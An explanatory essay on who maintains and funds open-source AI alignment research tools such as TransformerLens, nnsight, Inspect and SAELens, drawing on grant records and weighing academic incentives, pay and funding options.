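Neel Nanda wrote the TransformerLens library in 2022, after leaving the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic to do independent research. In a note on the project page, Nanda recalls being extremely frustrated by the free tools then available. There was good software for training and running models, but little for examining their internals. Anthropic had an in-house tool for this called Garcon, which inspired the main features of TransformerLens.

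Nanda later moved to Google DeepMind and stopped working on the library, and Bryce Meyer took over maintaining it. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that mostly supported work on AI risk, awarded Meyer $50,000 to improve open-source interpretability tools. The fund made the grant in August 2023, according to a list posted by Zhang, one of its managers.

In 2025 Meyer sought more money through Manifund, a website where donors pay for projects directly. He asked for $10,000 to work on the library for two months, plus $3,000 for a junior contributor he was mentoring. According to Manifund's *TransformerLens Bridge Funding*, $30,000 would let him manage the library for the rest of the year. Nanda, who had suggested that Meyer apply, gave $13,000 after disclosing that several of his own projects would benefit. Meyer later reported that full-time development was funded until the end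 of the year.

The maintainer of TransformerLens was raising money two months at a time, even though one supporter of the funding application counted more than 500 public code repositories that relied on the software. Some belonged to Meta and to the safety organisations Apollo Research, Redwood Research and METR.

Meyer was also redesigning the library. Until then, the developers had to rewrite every type of model inside TransformerLens so that the same research code would work on all of them. This was slow, and any difference from the original model could cause errors. The new version leaves the original model's code unchanged and adds an adapter, a short piece of code that identifies the model's parts for TransformerLens. Meyer put the old version's total at 200 supported models. The new version supports about 9,000, from 48 families, according to *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026).

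Jonah Larson, a software engineer with ten years' experience in business software and other tools, became the main maintainer in February 2026, when Meyer needed to step back. Meyer had introduced Larson to the library when they worked together in an earlier job, and Larson had been contributing since autumn 2025. Meyer helped to finish version 3.0, which came out on 17 April. The announcement doesn't say who pays Larson.

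The handover went well, but it depended on Meyer happening to know a capable engineer who found the subject interesting. No funder had advertised the job or set aside money for a successor.

Version 3.0 also took a lot of upkeep that users may never notice. The old version adjusted a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) when loading it, to make some analyses easier, but the new one leaves them unchanged. Someone who reruns a 2024 study could get different internal numbers unless they turn on a compatibility mode. Larson also kept the old names for parts of a model working so that existing research code would still run. This work wouldn't make a research paper, though skipping it could have disrupted hundreds of projects.

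### Who maintains the other tools

Universities maintain some alignment infrastructure. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), based at Northeastern University and funded by the US National Science Foundation, runs large open models on shared computers. Researchers use its Python library, nnsight, to send it experiments like those they would run in TransformerLens. This lets university groups study the activations of models too large for their own machines.

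The UK government's AI Security Institute develops Inspect, a framework for writing and running tests of AI systems. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains an evaluation harness that runs many standard benchmarks on language models in a consistent way.

Two other tools help researchers work with sparse autoencoders, which are meant to split a model's activations into features that people can understand, such as one that responds to legal language. Researchers use SAELens to train and analyse the autoencoders, and the website Neuronpedia to explore the features. Both are projects of Decode Research, a non-profit.

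| Tool | Who maintains it | Who has paid | For how long | Paper about the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Larson, with Meyer | Charitable donors, for Meyer's work | Short grants, one for two months | Users cite the code |
| NDIF and nnsight | A university team | US National Science Foundation | Several years | Yes |
| Inspect | A government institute and outside contributors | UK government | Part of the institute's budget | Users cite the code |
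| Neuronpedia | Decode Research | Several charitable funders | Separate grants since 2023 | Users cite the website |
| SAELens | Decode Research and outside contributors | Charitable donors | Separate grants since 2023 | Users cite the code |
| EleutherAI's harness | A non-profit and outside contributors | Donations and grants | Varies | Yes |

Only one of these six projects is based mainly at a university, and it is one of the two with a paper. That fits the idea that academics need something to publish, but six well-known tools are not a representative sample. The table also leaves out academics who help maintain tools based elsewhere, such as a PhD student who fixes bugs in SAELens. To find the share of maintainers who are academics, someone would have to list every tool above a certain level of use, identify everyone who reviewed or made changes in the past year, and record their employers.

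The table shows more about how secure each tool's funding is. The two tools with public money have had institutional support, while most of the others have had to keep raising funds. Even a government tool can depend partly on donors. Manifund lists a grant of about $20,000 in October 2025 for Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests that run in Inspect.

Grants can also be limited to specific work. Decode Research had money from several sources when it asked donors to pay for one computing task, but none of it was for that task, according to Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*. Each funding request takes time that the developers could spend on the tools.

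### Do academics build benchmarks and leave upkeep to others?

If academic incentives explain who does this work, we would expect academics to prefer tools that lead quickly to a paper. A benchmark suits them because they can publish it as soon as it is ready, at NeurIPS for example, then move on and leave any upkeep to someone else.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark tests whether a model has knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Researchers use it to study unlearning, which tries to remove such knowledge from a trained model. According to Manifund, a PhD student and an undergraduate received $190,000 for the project in January 2024 and used it to pay consultants to develop about 3,600 questions. That comes to about $53 a question. Manifund calls WMDP the standard benchmark for hazardous knowledge in unlearning research.

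The students got nearly four times as much for one benchmark, WMDP, as Meyer got from his 2023 grant. But WMDP needed experts in several dangerous subjects, so the amounts don't show that the donor valued benchmarks more than software maintenance. A benchmark also needs less maintenance than a library that has to work with every new type of model. Academics might therefore choose benchmarks because they can finish them, even without any pressure to publish.

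People outside the usual academic path build benchmarks too. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Joshua Clymer $1,500 to rent computers for experiments on whether models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. This was the first technical project in the field for Clymer, who had previously worked on communications and on attracting people to AI safety. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports that both the benchmark and a paper came out. A small grant can be enough for a benchmark because the work has a clear endpoint.

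The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a university project that has to keep a service running after publishing a paper about it. Large public grants for research infrastructure can pay for engineers to do this, but most professors' ordinary grants can't.

TransformerLens is the biggest problem for the hypothesis that academic incentives are the main cause of poor upkeep. Nanda was an independent researcher when the library began and then joined a company, so no tenure committee was counting Nanda's papers. Nanda still went back to research and left the upkeep to someone else, as a professor might have done. If the hypothesis were right, a popular tool outside universities should have had less trouble paying its maintainer.

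Academic incentives probably explain why few assistant professors volunteer to take over a software library for alignment research, but not why donors who know its value still pay for it a few months at a time.

### Pay and access to models

Higher pay elsewhere is part of the explanation. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *April 2023* that the Long-Term Future Fund often offered people about 70% of what they would earn in industry, without health insurance or an office. Its grants also offered less security than a job. Some of the researchers it funded could have earned over $400,000 a year doing similar work at an AI company.

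Meyer's request for $10,000 for two months is equivalent to $60,000 a year. If the work was full-time, this would match the fund's 70% rule only for someone who could earn about $86,000 in industry. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, thought that self-employed people should get 20–40% more than employees to cover insurance, taxes and other costs. By that standard, $60,000 is equivalent to a salary of about $43,000 to $50,000. The median American research software engineer (RSE) who answered the 2022 survey earned roughly twice that.

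Low pay makes it hard to recruit and keep maintainers, but some people choose this work anyway. Larson came to TransformerLens from business software. Joseph Bloom, who released SAELens, later took a government job at the UK AI Security Institute, where salaries are unlikely to match those at AI companies.

Some alignment research is well funded. Manifund reports that Timaeus, a research group Manifund helped start, merged with another organisation, Resolution, and received $160 million from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving. One percent of that grant would pay for an engineer for more than twelve years, assuming a cost of $130,000 a year ($100,000 in salary plus 30% for benefits and taxes). Low pay for maintainers therefore results partly from what donors choose to support.

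Access to models and computing better explains which tools get built, and where. Employees of AI companies can study unreleased models with internal tools like Garcon, which the companies have good reason to pay to maintain. Outsiders have to build their own tools and mostly use them on models anyone can download. An outsider who maintains a public tool may stop using the tool after joining a company, and lose the best reason to fix it.

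Most of the early work with TransformerLens didn't need expensive computers. Nanda argued that many important problems in interpretability could be studied with a small model in a free online notebook. Limited computing power is a much bigger obstacle to studying large models, which is why NDIF exists, but limited computing power doesn't explain why so few people were available to update TransformerLens when new models came out.

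### Status outside universities

AI safety researchers can also earn status in ways that have little to do with journals or conferences. They often publish on online forums first, and funders may treat those posts as finished research. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid $40,000 to turn work they had posted online into academic papers, with help from outside writers. The fund's managers thought academic criticism would make the work more rigorous, and they wanted to spare senior alignment researchers the effort of learning academic conventions.

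Some funders are wary of those conventions. Habryka recommended a $220,000 grant to Alexander Turner, but regretted how formally Turner had presented some earlier theorems about AI systems seeking power. He thought the formality had led people to read too much into the results, and that this often happened with academic work when researchers were trying to make a field look legitimate. An assistant professor who wrote that way to satisfy a tenure committee could become less appealing to funders like him.

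A public grant can improve someone's reputation. Manifund (2025) argues that its published grants and the comments on them help recipients raise money and hire later, and also show which kinds of work the community respects. Training courses provide credentials too. When the Long-Term Future Fund considered an application from Bloom in early 2023, a reference placed Bloom among the top three participants in ARENA, a course that teaches interpretability using TransformerLens.

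Bloom's example shows that building a tool can help a researcher's career. In July 2023, after six months as an independent researcher, Bloom received $25,000 through Manifund. The grant funded another six months, during which Bloom released SAELens and worked with DeepMind on a related project. Bloom then got the job at the AI Security Institute without needing a long list of journal articles. However, this is a single case, which Manifund chose as one of its best grants while asking for donations. Manifund's account doesn't cover people who built tools that nobody adopted.

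Starting a tool seems to bring more of this status than maintaining one. Manifund's list of its greatest successes consists mostly of people and organisations it funded early, including Neuronpedia, which received its first $2,500 from Manifund donors. Meyer got plenty of public praise too. On a page where Meyer was trying to raise a few months' pay, Callum McDougall, who created the ARENA course, called keeping such libraries running neglected and difficult, and thought Meyer was doing an awesome job.

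The alignment research community looks more like academia than its members might expect, because both give the most recognition to people who start something new. Academia rewards them with tenure, while the alignment community rewards them with grants and jobs. A useful study would compare the later jobs of people who started alignment tools with those of people who took them over, including those who left the field.

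### What funders have paid for

The Long-Term Future Fund's grants show the same preference. Between May 2023 and March 2024, the fund paid out about $5.4 million, mostly as stipends for a few months of research or study. Few recipients worked mainly on shared tools. The largest grant for such work was $275,000 to an anonymous recipient for an interpretability platform for language models.

The fund also became stricter about funding interpretability, because other organisations were paying for more of it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a mild to moderate change, meant partly to encourage other kinds of technical safety work. It could still harm the upkeep of interpretability libraries, because funders interested in new results won't necessarily pay for the software used to produce them.

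Managers could disagree sharply over maintenance work. One grant of $99,330 went to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a non-profit that maintained about 15 websites and other projects for people interested in AI safety. The manager who investigated it was strongly in favour, but two others worried that the group was doing too many things and that the quality might put newcomers off. Habryka argued that good infrastructure work often helps many people in small ways that are hard to see. The grant passed after a vote. Maintainers of a software library face a similar difficulty, since few users will notice the errors that maintenance prevents.

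Nanda understands the value of TransformerLens better than most, but has donated mostly to other work. Nanda's public Manifund account shows about $587,000 in donations, most of it other people's money that Nanda was trusted to give away. TransformerLens, SAELens and Inspect Evals together received about $39,500, or 7%. A fellowship for writing about AI received $60,000, and the research organisation Forethought received $200,000. Nanda gave Meyer the full $13,000 for the first two months, so the small total for these tools may reflect how little maintainers ask for. It is unclear whether a maintainer who asked for two years' salary would get it.

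The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026. *Closing the LTFF* explains that the fund's managers wanted to do other things, and that grants to individuals could create legal difficulties for the charity that hosted it. The managers will direct up to three-quarters of the remaining money, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new scheme in which donors choose which evaluators' rankings to follow. A lone maintainer can still apply, because the scheme accepts applications from individuals, and it plans a round about every three months.

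The rest goes to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which is less promising for established tools. EA Funds, which runs it, wants to support people starting something new, typically with less than $150,000. An existing organisation can apply for a new project, but it would be hard to present four more years of fixing bugs as a new project. The fund's argument for small early grants is reasonable, because many large funders won't consider an application for $25,000, but someone else will have to pay for the tools that succeed.

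### What funders could do

The most direct solution is to pay a maintainer's salary for several years. At $130,000 a year, one engineer would cost $390,000 over three years. The Transformative AI Fund expects to give that much only in rare cases. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* offers enough, at $300,000 to $1 million for projects lasting up to three years, but it is for new methods of detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour in AI models. A maintainer would have to add a research project to qualify, and that project could take up the time meant for upkeep.

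Long grants also have risks. Researchers might switch to a better library in the second year while the funder keeps paying for the old one. The funder could review use every year and promise six months' pay if it decides to stop, which would give the engineer time to find another job and help users move. The engineer might also leave. Paying a successor to work alongside them for three months would cost about $32,500, and an overlap like Meyer and Larson's would then depend less on luck.

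Another option is to pay for engineers in university groups, as funders already do for research posts. In September 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended $116,072 for a postdoc on interpretability in the lab of David Bau, who leads NDIF (Open Philanthropy, *Northeastern University*, 2023). An engineer hired this way would get a university's benefits and work beside people who use the tool every day. But the professor might ask the engineer to write code for the lab's next paper, and outside users would have to wait. The grant could reserve, say, three days a week for the public tool. The job would still end with the grant unless the university agreed to continue it.

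Prizes are simpler, because funders can see what a person has already done. The Long-Term Future Fund gave some grants for past work, including $14,880 each to two people who had studied what happens when a system optimises an imperfect measure of success. A funder could do the same for maintainers. However, only people who can afford to work first and be paid later can take part, and judges may remember a tool's famous creator better than the person who has maintained it since. A maintenance prize should therefore go to whoever did most of the work on recent releases, though it would not guarantee next year's updates.

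Funders could also require the researchers they support to cite their tools. This would be easy, but for TransformerLens it would currently credit the wrong people. The project's recommended citation is to its code repository, with Nanda and Bloom as authors and 2022 as the year. Like later contributors to BLAST and EEGLAB, Meyer and Larson would get no citations unless the project changed its recommended citation or published a paper that included them as authors. Citations also do little for an engineer who doesn't plan to apply for academic jobs.

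The organisations that use a tool could pay for it themselves. If Meta, Apollo Research, Redwood Research, METR and Decode Research each paid $26,000 a year, they could employ one engineer for TransformerLens. But each would benefit just as much if the other four paid. A large funder could get around this by offering to match their contributions, or by adding a small amount for shared tools to each research grant.

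For a library with hundreds of dependent projects, the best of these options is a salary for several years, preferably at an organisation with at least two engineers who know the code. Smaller tools may not need anyone full time, so one team could look after several of them, as Decode Research does with Neuronpedia and SAELens and as central groups of research software engineers do at universities. Prizes and citation rules are worth adding, but neither gives a maintainer enough to live on.

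### Automating upkeep

AI may greatly reduce the work of maintenance. Larson is developing a tool that uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to draft adapters for TransformerLens. A contributor would name a type of model and get a first version of its adapter. Larson hopes to automate the whole process eventually.

Writing an adapter is a good task for AI because the result is easy to check. TransformerLens can run a model with and without the adapter and compare the outputs, and if they differ, the adapter is wrong. The redesign made this possible, since each new type of model now needs only an adapter instead of a complete rewrite. Meyer's work therefore probably saved more effort than AI could have saved under the old design.

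However, the main set of checks is written for transformers, the design behind most language models, and doesn't cover models that use a different design called Mamba. The developers wrote 81 separate tests for those. If a company releases a model with an unfamiliar design, someone will have to decide what a correct adapter should do before an AI system can check its own work.

Other maintenance work involves choices that affect users. Larson has to decide how long to support old code, since each extra year helps existing projects but makes the library harder to maintain. An AI system could estimate how many projects a change would break and rewrite much of their code, but someone would still have to decide whether the disruption was worth it and answer to users if it wasn't. Funders should expect automation to reduce the hours a library needs, perhaps enough for one engineer to maintain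 several, but should still make sure someone is responsible for each library.

Knowing which tools researchers need matters more when programming takes less work. A 2026 survey asked AI safety researchers what open-source tools, or new features in existing ones, would make their work easier. Its organiser had helped build TransformerLens 3.0 and wanted to give newcomers a list of useful projects, partly so they could build a reputation without first finding a mentor. The survey was due to close on 1 September, with the results to follow.

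Such a list could stop people from spending months on tools that nobody wants. But the survey had no question about who would maintain the tools on it, and newcomers who build a tool to get a job may have little time to maintain it after they're hired. A funder that pays for anything on the list should agree with the builder at the start on who will maintain it for the next two years, and include that person's pay in the grant.
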